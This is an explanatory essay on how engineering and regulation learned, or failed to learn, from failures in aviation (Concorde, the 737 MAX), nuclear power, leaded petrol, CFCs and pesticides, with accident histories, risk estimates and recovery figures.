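The worst incident came in June 1979, during a take-off from Washington. One tyre deflated and another burst, and debris punctured three fuel tanks. Fuel leaked at four kilograms a second, but the crew landed safely 24 minutes later. The manufacturer then studied the risk and concluded that tyre bursts were more likely and more dangerous than engineers had assumed at certification. Airlines fitted stronger wheels and tyres and a system to detect low tyre pressure, and began to inspect the tyres before every take-off. The manufacturer judged the risk of fire to be limited, partly because the holes had been small. After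 further trials in 1980, engineers decided that the underside of the wing did not need protection.

These changes seem to have prevented the failure that people had already seen. Concorde's tyres still burst, but in later incidents only secondary debris, such as pieces of the landing gear door, punctured the tanks.

On 25 July 2000 a Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a 43-centimetre metal strip that had fallen from an airliner departing five minutes earlier. The strip cut a tyre, fuel caught fire under the wing, and the aircraft crashed less than 90 seconds after the tyre failed. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Aérospatiale / BAC Concorde 101 F-BTSC, Tuesday 25 July 2000* records 109 deaths on board and four on the ground.

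The investigation was as thorough as Downer's theory would suggest. Investigators traced the strip to a DC-10 in Houston, where they found the gap it had left on an engine. They then had Concorde tyres run over similar strips at high speed. In one test the tyre threw off pieces weighing eleven and seven kilograms. The designers had assumed pieces of only four pounds (1.8 kilograms) when they showed that debris striking the engine housings would not disable the engines.

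Concorde's engineers had warnings and acted on them, but they had seen too few tyre bursts to know how much worse one could be. If Concorde had flown as much as the 737, it would probably have had a fire much sooner, while the design was still new.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 had more service experience behind it than almost any other aircraft. For the MAX version, Boeing wanted larger engines that burned less fuel. The 737 sits low on its wheels, so engineers had to mount the new engines further forward, which sometimes made the nose pitch up. Boeing added software called MCAS instead of redesigning the airframe. MCAS pushed the nose down automatically and made the aircraft handle more like the previous model. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, the FAA certified the MAX under a lighter process for existing designs, which assumed that new 737s were largely the same as those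 already approved.

MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly, and most pilots did not know the software existed. *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) reports that one MAX crashed twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were less than four months old.

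The 737 MAX was nominally a continuation of a stable design, but its crashes killed 346 people. Half a century of flights in earlier 737s provided useful evidence about the parts that had not changed, but not about MCAS, which no earlier 737 had.

Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for "light modifications", but cannot define exactly where one ends and the other begins. The lighter process was faster, so Boeing also had a commercial reason to treat the change as small.

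After the first 737 MAX crash, investigators had a wreck, flight data and a suspect system, but airlines kept flying the plane for another nineteen weeks. Regulators grounded it worldwide only after the second crash. They had moved faster with Concorde. Three weeks after the Paris crash, BEA and its British counterpart issued a safety recommendation while they were still working out how the damage had spread. Regulators withdrew Concorde's certificate, and the fleet stayed on the ground for more than a year. Grounding Concorde was a much easier decision, though, because only a few were left and hardly anyone depended on them.

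Boeing's software change appears to have worked. The company's 2026 summary lists no further hull losses for the MAX through 2025. It gives the plane a lifetime rate of 0.27 hull losses per million departures, about a quarter of the average for all Western-built jets since 1959.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside the panel were empty. Early reports suggested that someone had failed to fit the bolts. Downer found this more worrying than a subtle fault, because securing bolts is among the easiest parts of making an aircraft reliable. The harder parts, such as giving up a profitable innovation for a safety benefit that nobody can measure, depend on managers' judgement, and mistakes can take many years to appear in the accident record.

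## Nuclear reactors: too few and too varied to learn from in the same way

Engineers have been building power reactors for about as long as jet airliners, and both need roughly the same reliability per hour of operation. But Downer argues that the methods that made flying safe will not work for nuclear power, because there are too few reactors and they differ too much from one another.

The main danger in a reactor is heat. A reactor splits uranium atoms to boil water, and the radioactive fragments of those atoms keep giving off heat after the reactor has shut down. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt (a core melt, or meltdown) and release radioactive material.

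In January 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted 415 operating reactors and a total of 20,551 reactor-years of operation, or about 180 million hours. Western-built jets have flown about eleven times as many hours, and each year they add more than twenty times as many as reactors do.

Reactors also lack design stability. Some use ordinary water for cooling, others heavy water or gas, and each type has gone through several generations. Even two reactors of the same type and generation differ, because manufacturers adapt each plant to local earthquake and flood risks. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that the designs of the failed reactors had little bearing on plants elsewhere. Downer points out that, by the same argument, years without an accident at one plant are not evidence that another is safe.

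The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore has to predict a reactor's safety from tests and calculations. Aviation regulators only appear to do this. Downer says that even if all of the roughly 400 reactors of 2011 had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, the record would be only about a tenth as long as needed to demonstrate the reliability the NRC requires.

That depends on the requirement. Four hundred reactors running for 55 years would give 22,000 reactor-years, which by the rule of three would exclude rates above one in 7,300 reactor-years. The NRC's goal for core damage is one in 10,000 reactor-years, according to Raju's *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014), so the record would be only slightly too short to show that reactors meet it. For accidents that also release large amounts of radioactivity, the goal is one in a million, and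 the record would be more than a hundred times too short.

### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

The first estimates of the chance of a disastrous reactor accident were little more than guesses. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, polled experts and put it at around one in a million per reactor-year. The commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1966 General Electric got the same number by assuming that a reactor had three safety systems, each of which would fail once in a hundred years, independently of the others.

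The first thorough attempt to estimate the chance of a meltdown was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took sixty people three years. The team started with possible faults, such as a burst pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system then worked or failed. To estimate the chance that a system would fail, they worked backwards to the pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could cause it, for which they had some data. Adding up the frequencies of all the paths that ended in a meltdown gave an estimate of one per 20,000 reactor-years.

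Almost all of this rested on calculation. The relevant reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which ruled out only rates above one meltdown per 67 reactor-years. The study team expected the rate to fall, because cars and aircraft had become safer as people built more of them and gained experience. Downer rejects this comparison.

According to an NRC history of the project, the summary presented its low probabilities with more confidence than the data justified. After an outside review that began in 1977, the NRC announced that it did not consider the study's estimates of overall risk reliable. The method remained in use, and manufacturers now use it to claim much lower accident rates. Westinghouse calculated one core-damage accident per two million reactor-years for its AP1000, and Areva one per 1.4 million for its EPR.

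These figures, like the redundancy calculations for aircraft, depend heavily on the assumption that backup systems fail independently. Raju gives the example of Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese power station where a tsunami in March 2011 disabled twelve of the thirteen backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing exactly twelve in a year would be about one in a hundred billion.

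Confidence in the calculations also made governments less prepared for accidents. Downer reports that American evacuation plans focused on small leaks, and that the NRC's fallout models covered only fifty miles at the time of the Fukushima accident. Operators commonly built several reactors on one site, where trouble at one could endanger the others.

### Prediction and record

Five reactor cores have melted in the three best-known accidents. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply. A power surge destroyed Chernobyl's fourth reactor in 1986. At Fukushima, three reactors lost their cooling after a tsunami cut off their power. If the *Reactor Safety Study*'s core-melt rate had applied to every reactor in the world, we would expect about one melt by January 2026.

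| Estimate | Core melts counted | Reactor-years per core melt |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse's prediction for the AP1000 | none (calculated) | 2,000,000 |
| *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) | none (calculated) | 20,000 |
| Three best-known accidents, Fukushima as one | 3 in 20,551 reactor-years | 6,850 |
| Three best-known accidents, Fukushima as three | 5 in 20,551 reactor-years | 4,110 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 in 15,247 reactor-years | 2,541 |
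| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 in 15,247 reactor-years | 1,906 |
| Two estimates that Downer cites | varies with the definition | 3,000; 1,300–3,600 |

Raju thinks that counting Fukushima once is a mistake, because all three reactors contributed to the total operating time. This is right for calculating how often a reactor melts. But a standard statistical test of the prediction assumes independent accidents, and a single tsunami caused these three. If the 1975 rate were correct, the chance of at least three independent core melts by now would be about 9%, and the chance of at least five would be 0.4%. So the record fits the study poorly if Fukushima counts as one accident, and nearly refutes it if Fukushima counts as three.

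The study also gave its probabilities a margin of error of a factor of five either way, which would include one core melt per 4,000 reactor-years. And it covered only the kinds of water-cooled reactor used in the United States, which excludes Chernobyl. But Raju's longer list adds two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany, which push the rate well outside the study's margin. Whether they belong on the list is debatable, because one of the Saint-Laurent accidents melted 50 kilograms of fuel, and a large American reactor holds about 100 tons.

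The manufacturers' figures fit the record much worse. If every reactor so far had been as safe as Westinghouse says the AP1000 is, the chance of even one core melt would have been only about 1%. Raju concludes that the record rules out such low rates, even if safety has improved exponentially over time. None of the reactors whose cores melted was an AP1000 or an EPR, but the new designs have too little service experience to support their own figures, and the older calculations were too optimistic.

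Estimates for the worst accidents also differ. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) gives a 14% chance of an accident at the top level of the international scale in any five years, or about one every 33 years. The risk researchers Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette expect one or two disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima per century, according to ISHN's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*. Only those two accidents have reached the top level, so nobody can estimate the rate precisely.

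### Chernobyl's earlier warnings

Chernobyl's fourth reactor was an RBMK, a large Soviet design with two dangerous features. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the IAEA's safety advisory group, explains both.

An RBMK uses graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going. Steam absorbs fewer, so when the water boils, the reaction speeds up and makes more heat and more steam. The void coefficient measures this effect, and it is positive if steam increases the reaction. The RBMK's design documents gave a negative value, but in a reactor with well-used fuel the true value was strongly positive, and it grew as operators withdrew control rods.

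The other problem was the control rods, which operators lower into a reactor to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. In the RBMK, a length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods. When a rod was fully withdrawn, this graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced that water. Full insertion took 18 seconds, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core for the first few seconds.

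Soviet engineers had warnings of both problems:

- In November 1975 a fuel channel failed in the first RBMK, at Leningrad, and radioactivity escaped. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. A government commission saw that the design was at fault, and in 1976 it recommended a faster shutdown system and more work on the steam effect. Neither recommendation led to action in time.
- In late 1983 physicists starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania measured the rod effect directly. Their colleagues found it in the same weeks at Chernobyl's fourth reactor, the one that later exploded. The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and promised changes to the design, but never made them. The plants did not adopt the interim limit he proposed on the number of fully withdrawn rods.

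One useful rule came out of Leningrad. According to Nuclear Engineering International, operators had to shut down the reactor if the control rods still in the core amounted to fewer than 15 full rods. But staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rule was meant to keep the power even across a very large core. Nobody had told them that breaking it made the reactor unstable. The instruments for checking the number of rods were 50 metres from the control desk, and each calculation took 10 to 15 minutes.

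On the night of 25–26 April 1986 the staff were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down. The power fell far too low, and they withdrew nearly all the rods to raise it again. It reached only 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700, but they decided to go ahead. According to a later calculation, the equivalent of eight rods remained in the core. Thirty-six seconds into the test, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Alarms registered a power surge three seconds later, and within ten seconds the reactor was breaking apart. The IAEA's advisers could not say for certain what started the surge, but thought the rods had probably been decisive.

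Downer's argument does not explain this accident well. The warnings came from reactors of the same design, and one came from the reactor that later exploded, so the lessons applied directly. The Soviet nuclear industry failed to act on the warnings for other reasons. Many people in the industry believed the dangerous combination of conditions would never occur. Plants did not share information, and the Chernobyl staff did not know what had really happened at Leningrad. The regulator had too little independence to insist on changes that would interrupt production. The designers had arranged the emergency system partly to keep electricity flowing to the grid, and intended to drop all the rods at once only if the plant lost power completely.

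A Soviet commission that reviewed the design found that the designers knew about the faults but had not calculated how bad the consequences could be. Still, they clearly knew the remedies. Less than six weeks after the accident, the authorities announced extra absorbers in the core, a minimum of thirty rods instead of fifteen, and new stops to keep most rods partly inserted. Engineers later cut the emergency insertion time to 2.5 seconds.

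In late August 1986, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident by breaking rules. They did not mention the rod effect, so for a while other countries were trying to learn from the accident without having been told its main cause. The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet account plausible and largely repeated it. In 1992 they withdrew much of it, having learned that several of the actions described as violations had broken no rule, although they still thought the staff had acted very unwisely.

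### What the industry changed

The American response to Three Mile Island was much better. Hardly any radiation had reached the public, but investigators found bad management, poor maintenance, and operator and design errors. The NRC demanded better training and emergency procedures. In the same year, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and circulates reports of problems. The utilities had a strong motive, since an accident at any plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. After Chernobyl, operators around the world set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

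Sharing a lesson did not always fix the equipment. *Your Book Review*, an essay on a history of American reactor risk, describes a later near miss at Davis-Besse in Ohio, a plant nearly identical to Three Mile Island. In twenty minutes the reactor had twelve malfunctions, including a relief valve that stuck open as the one at Three Mile Island had. This time the operators restored cooling before the core could melt.

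After Fukushima, many operators bought portable pumps and generators that they could bring in if a disaster disabled the fixed ones. This lesson transfers easily between designs, because every reactor needs cooling after shutdown. Downer accepts that such general lessons exist, but thinks the kind of detailed lessons that have made aircraft so reliable are much rarer in nuclear power.

There is some evidence that all this worked. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette compared accidents by their cost in dollars, which gave them more than three times as many cases as studies based on the official severity scale. The University of Sussex reports that they analysed over 200 accidents and found that accidents had become much less frequent. The improvement came from preventing moderate and large accidents, but a substantial risk of extreme ones remained.

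That is roughly what we should expect from iteration. Operators have learned to deal with stuck valves and failed pumps because they have seen many of them, but they have seen very few disasters on the scale of Fukushima. Near misses can partly make up for this lack of experience. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) used them in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* to estimate how often cores in older Western plants would be damaged. Near misses help with failures that give some warning, but less with a tsunami that overwhelms every backup at once.

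Coal kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, which is a strong reason to disagree with the historian Serhii Plokhy. Plokhy, who has studied six nuclear disasters, concludes that reactors remain too dangerous despite the safety features engineers add after each one, according to The New Republic. Common estimates put coal at about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution, gas at about 3, and nuclear, wind and solar each below 0.1. Reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026). Producing that much from coal would kill about 68,000 people a year at that rate. Nobody knows how many cancers Chernobyl will eventually cause, but even tens of thousands of deaths would leave nuclear power far safer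 than coal.

### Lost land and national phase-outs

Deaths per terawatt-hour leave out much of the damage from a meltdown. The Soviet government evacuated a zone reaching thirty kilometres from Chernobyl, and most of it is still closed to ordinary settlement. A circle of that radius covers about 2,800 square kilometres. The German reactor safety organisation GRS (2024) also describes widespread contamination farther away in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. Some of the land will become usable again as the radioactivity decays, but the loss was in effect permanent for the people who had to leave.

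The *Reactor Safety Study* had predicted smaller consequences even for its worst accident, which would force people to leave about 750 square kilometres and cause $14 billion of damage (about $60 billion in 2016 money). It put the chance of that accident at one in a billion per reactor-year. Fukushima is a fairer test of these estimates than Chernobyl, because its reactors were of a type that the study covered, while Chernobyl's was a different kind and had no full containment building. SGR's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (2016) puts the expected cost of Fukushima at $170 billion or more. Some of that covers losses that the *Reactor Safety Study* left out, such as damage to the plant itself, but the study still seems to have underestimated both the consequences and the probability of a bad accident.

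Accidents have also helped to end nuclear power in some countries. RenewEconomy lists five that have abandoned it: Italy in 1990, Kazakhstan in 1999, Lithuania in 2009, Germany in 2023 and Taiwan in 2025. Italians voted against nuclear power the year after Chernobyl, and Germany settled on its final phase-out after Fukushima. Lithuania closed its two RBMKs at Ignalina as a condition of joining the European Union. Kazakhstan's only reactor closed for other reasons. A later government can reverse a phase-out, but it may have to replace the plants and skilled workers the country has lost.

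No accident has ended the use of nuclear reactors, or even of the RBMK design. Wikipedia's *RBMK* lists seven still running in Russia in April 2024, all with safety modifications. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has roughly halved since 1996, to 9%, but reactors with a combined capacity of 78 gigawatts are under construction in fifteen countries, according to the IEA. Of the reactors begun in the past decade, 94% are of Chinese or Russian design. If countries keep building the same few models, the industry could gain some of the uniformity that Downer finds missing, but a hidden flaw would then be present in many more plants, as one was in the RBMKs.

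## Leaded petrol and CFCs: harm that showed itself decades later

Leaded petrol and CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) did harm for decades while few people knew about it. Society survived both and could have corrected the mistake at any time, but there was no signal like the radiation alarms that went off at a Swedish power station two days after the Chernobyl explosion. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, had a leading part in inventing both products. In 1921 he found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and in 1928 his team found that a CFC made a safe refrigerant.

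### Lag and persistence

The longer harm takes to show, the more of the substance people release before they stop. Some substances also stay in the air, soil or body and go on doing harm after people stop using them.

Suppose factories release one tonne of a gas every year for 25 years, about as long as it took to build a persuasive case against DDT, and then stop. Suppose also that each year's harm is proportional to the amount of gas in the air. If the gas stays in the air for τ years on average, the amount present after t years of releases is τ(1 − e^(−t/τ)) tonnes. For a gas that stays one year, that is never more than about one tonne, and 96% of the total harm has already happened when releases stop. CFC-12, once the most common refrigerant, stays about 100 years. After 25 years of releases, 22 of the 25 tonnes would still be in the air, and a ban could not prevent the 88% of the total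 harm still to come.

The persistence of lead and CFCs has one advantage, which is that the evidence lasts too. Scientists eventually found lead from petrol in polar snow and CFCs in the air over the open ocean.

### Leaded petrol

Drivers in Dayton, Ohio, bought the first petrol containing tetraethyl lead in 1923. The additive prevented knock, the uneven burning of fuel in a cylinder, and so allowed more powerful engines. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold the additive under the name "Ethyl", which did not mention lead.

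The first failure was quick and obvious. In October 1924, five of the 49 men making the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, some after violent hallucinations, and most of the others fell ill. About ten more workers died at other plants in those years. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and in May 1925 the makers suspended sales.

That month the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, held a conference on the question. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that poisoning from exhaust would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. A committee of experts then had about seven months to investigate. It examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no clear case of poisoning from the fuel. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban,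 and sales resumed. The committee also warned that harm might appear after longer exposure, and asked the government to continue the study.

The government did not continue it. Manufacturers enclosed and ventilated their production lines, and the clusters of deaths stopped. So iteration fixed the harm that people could see, which probably made it easier to believe that the fuel itself was safe.

For the next four decades, most research on the subject came from an industry-funded laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Its director, Robert Kehoe, was also the chief medical adviser to the company that sold the additive. Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in everyone, that the body excretes about as much as it absorbs, and that levels below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood are harmless. He pointed to Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic and still had plenty of lead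 in their bodies, but they ate from lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe also insisted that critics had to prove harm, which few could do without a research programme of their own.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the problem by accident while measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. His samples kept picking up lead from the room, so he built one of the cleanest laboratories in the world. Using the same methods, he found much more lead near the surface of the ocean than in deep water, which meant that most of it had arrived recently. In 1965 he estimated that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Four years later, he and two colleagues reported that recent Greenland snow contained more than 200 times as much lead as ice from about 800 BC. Kehoe had assumed that the typical levels he measured were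 natural, but everyone he could have used for comparison already had too much lead.

The American phase-out of leaded petrol began largely because lead ruins catalytic converters. Carmakers had chosen these converters to cut other pollutants, as the Clean Air Act of 1970 required, so filling stations had to offer unleaded petrol from 1974. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also issued rules in 1973 to reduce lead in petrol for health reasons, and the rules survived a lawsuit from the Ethyl company.

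The best evidence that the phase-out was needed came from its early results. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by about half, and a national survey found that average blood lead fell by 37%. The EPA cut the permitted amount by about 90% in the mid-1980s, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it, in July 2021. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

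### How much harm lead did

The most detailed estimate for one country is *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood*, by McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022). They took blood measurements from national surveys since 1976 and used petrol consumption to estimate the levels of children born earlier. They converted blood lead into IQ points with a curve from previous studies and added up the losses for every American alive in 2015. The total was 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. People born in the late 1960s lost about 5.9 each.

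A loss of 2.6 IQ points is too small to notice in one child, and no short laboratory trial would have shown it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* uses leaded petrol as an analogy for this reason. The same loss matters much more across a population. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70. That share rises to 3.4% if everyone loses 2.6 points and to 5.4% if everyone loses 5.9.

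The estimate includes lead from paint, pipes and food cans. The 1976–80 survey gives a rough idea of petrol's share. If halving the lead in petrol lowered blood lead by 37%, removing all of it would have lowered blood lead by about 74%. That is probably too high, because canners were also giving up lead solder in those years, but petrol was very likely the largest source. The IQ curve is also uncertain, because children with more lead in their blood were often poorer, and researchers can only partly adjust for that. But the estimate leaves out heart disease, everyone who died before 2015 and every other country.

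### CFCs: a prediction before any damage

CFCs replaced refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could kill people when they leaked. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic, and hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found a CFC in the air all the way to Antarctica. The total was roughly equal to all that factories had ever made, so almost nothing was removing it.

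In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), then loses it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂) and can start again. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way. Because ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, Molina and Rowland expected ozone loss to cause more skin cancer, though nobody had yet observed any such loss.

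In 1970, several scientists suggested that supersonic airliners might deplete the ozone layer, and the investigations that followed found other threats to it, according to Morone and Woodhouse. So by 1974 a group of researchers was ready to check the claim that CFCs could deplete ozone.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 based on the theory that CFCs deplete ozone. Other uses kept growing, while the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984.

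In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Models built on Molina and Rowland's theory had not predicted the hole because they included only reactions between gases. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, explains that winter winds around Antarctica trap air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles make the chlorine far more destructive. Molina and Rowland had identified the cause correctly, but the models were badly wrong about where the damage would appear and how quickly.

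Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while researchers were still flying instruments through the ozone hole to confirm what caused it. The treaty at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Governments later agreed to phase CFCs out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest. By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

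Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues (2009) estimated what the treaty prevented by simulating a "world avoided" in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world had lost 67% of its ozone by 2065, and the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern summers by 2060. This is an upper estimate of the treaty's effect, because the researchers assumed that nobody would have acted even as the damage grew. But CFCs persist for so long that acting in 2040 would have left people with many decades of damage.

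Luck also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, noted that bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine. He thought that if industry had based its refrigerants on bromine, a catastrophic ozone hole would have covered the whole world by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

### When the ozone layer will recover

If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Antarctic recovery would come 79 years after the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

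The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because of an unusually strong polar vortex. NOAA reports that it averaged 25 million square kilometres and would have been roughly 3.5 million larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak.

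The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because its drafters assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that production would fall. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found both assumptions wrong. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% now escapes. Together, these figures imply emissions about nineteen times as high as they would be if 0.5% escaped and production had stayed at its 2000 level.

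The study estimates that the leaks could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years, to about 2073. The official date for those latitudes is 2040. The dates probably differ because the study tracks the chlorine and bromine left in the stratosphere, while the official date refers to ozone itself.

Countries can fix such problems only if someone measures the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were declaring almost no production. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members discussed building monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, mainly in the global South, but could not agree on a decision, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

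### Pesticides: fast and slow warnings together

Pesticides also did slow and persistent harm, but some of their faults showed up quickly and hurt the people using them. In the 1880s American farmers began using London Purple, an arsenic compound so toxic that it damaged their crops. Lead arsenate, developed in 1892, showed that an insecticide need not burn plants, and the market and the government then pushed manufacturers towards gentler products. Houseflies in Sweden were resistant to DDT by 1946, two years after it arrived there. Resistance cost farmers money, so companies, universities and governments studied it. They learned that insects adapt fastest when farmers spray often and the chemical lingers, which gave companies a commercial reason to develop less persistent pesticides.

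Damage to soil appeared much more slowly. Early tests raised some concern, but Morone and Woodhouse found that more reassuring tests got wider publicity, and farmers could see at once that their harvests were better. By the 1920s some orchard soils contained 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural level, and young trees grew poorly. Like the farmers, drivers who used leaded petrol noticed the benefit immediately, because their engines ran more smoothly.

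Customers sometimes forced a change before farmers saw any need for it. In 1925 a British family fell ill from arsenic on American apples. British newspapers ran nearly a thousand articles, editorials and cartoons about contaminated fruit, and the government threatened to ban American produce. American shippers then reduced the arsenic on exported fruit, but Americans continued to eat fruit with more residue than Britain allowed because farmers had a strong lobby in Congress.

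DDT was harder to correct because it builds up in body fat and seldom makes anyone obviously ill. In the late 1950s the average person carried 5 to 7 parts per million and farm workers about 17, and both figures roughly doubled in the 1960s. There was no solid evidence that this caused serious disease, but Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) drew attention to the damage to wildlife, including dead robins and fish kills of more than a million at a time. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972.

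DDT's main replacements break down much faster. In 1970, residues of DDT and similar chemicals in American food came close to the official limit. By the 1980s, people's intake of malathion, one of the replacements, was below 1% of its limit. Morone and Woodhouse reasonably count this as a gain for consumers. But some of the replacements are more immediately poisonous to the people who spray them, and later studies linked one, chlorpyrifos, to lower IQ in children whose mothers were exposed to it during pregnancy.

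### Why CFCs took so much less time than lead

The difference between how long the world took to deal with CFCs and with lead depends a great deal on when one starts and stops counting. The usual figures are about 15 years for CFCs and about 80 for lead.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 1923 | about 1930 |
| Early public warning by scientists | 1925 | 1974 |
| First US federal limits | 1973 | 1978 |
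| US ban (road fuel; CFC production) | 1996 | 1996 |
| Last countries to stop | 2021 | 2010 |

Americans used leaded petrol and CFCs for about half a century each before the first federal limits. After the early warning about each, the United States took 71 years to ban leaded petrol and 22 to ban CFCs. Of that 49-year difference, 44 years built up between the warning and the first limits, and only five between those limits and the ban.

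Part of the explanation is that Molina and Rowland had a theory before anyone observed the damage. Henderson had one too, but theirs was easier to check. It implied, for example, that the stratosphere should contain chlorine monoxide, and scientists found it there within a few years. Henderson had predicted a slow, widespread poisoning that nobody in 1925 knew how to measure.

Whether a substitute existed mattered less than who could profit from it. Engineers in the 1920s knew that ethanol prevented knock, and Midgley had tested it, but no company could control the supply of ethanol as it could a patented additive. CFC makers, however, could sell their own replacements. DuPont, the largest of them, resisted regulation for years, but began supporting international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

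Only a few companies made most of the CFCs, which also helped because governments had fewer parties to negotiate with. Lead additives came from even fewer companies, but this did not speed up their removal and may have slowed it, since a single industry could pay for most of the research.

Control over research is the most convincing of the four explanations. Universities and government agencies studied CFCs from the beginning, and industry could dispute their findings but not prevent them. Almost all the evidence on lead came from Kehoe's laboratory until Patterson, who had no connection with public health, measured lead independently.

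A competing explanation is that the EPA opened only in 1970, so for most of the 48 years between Henderson's warning and the first limits, no federal agency was responsible for regulating vehicle exhaust. CFCs came under suspicion four years after the EPA opened. Two cases are too few to show which explanation matters more.

### What recovered and what did not

Blood lead levels recovered fastest. When exposure stops, half of the lead in a person's blood is gone within about a month, although bones store it for decades. Young American children now average less than 1 microgram per decilitre, down from about 15 in the late 1970s. Some wildlife also recovered. The United States outside Alaska and Hawaii had 417 known nesting pairs of bald eagles in 1963 and more than 70,000 by 2019, because of the DDT ban and legal protection.

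Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year. That year governments amended the Montreal Protocol to cover HFCs, and world production and consumption of them peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The Secretariat projects that the amendment will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Governments acted much earlier than they had on CFCs, partly because the treaty, its scientific panels and its fund for poorer countries already existed.

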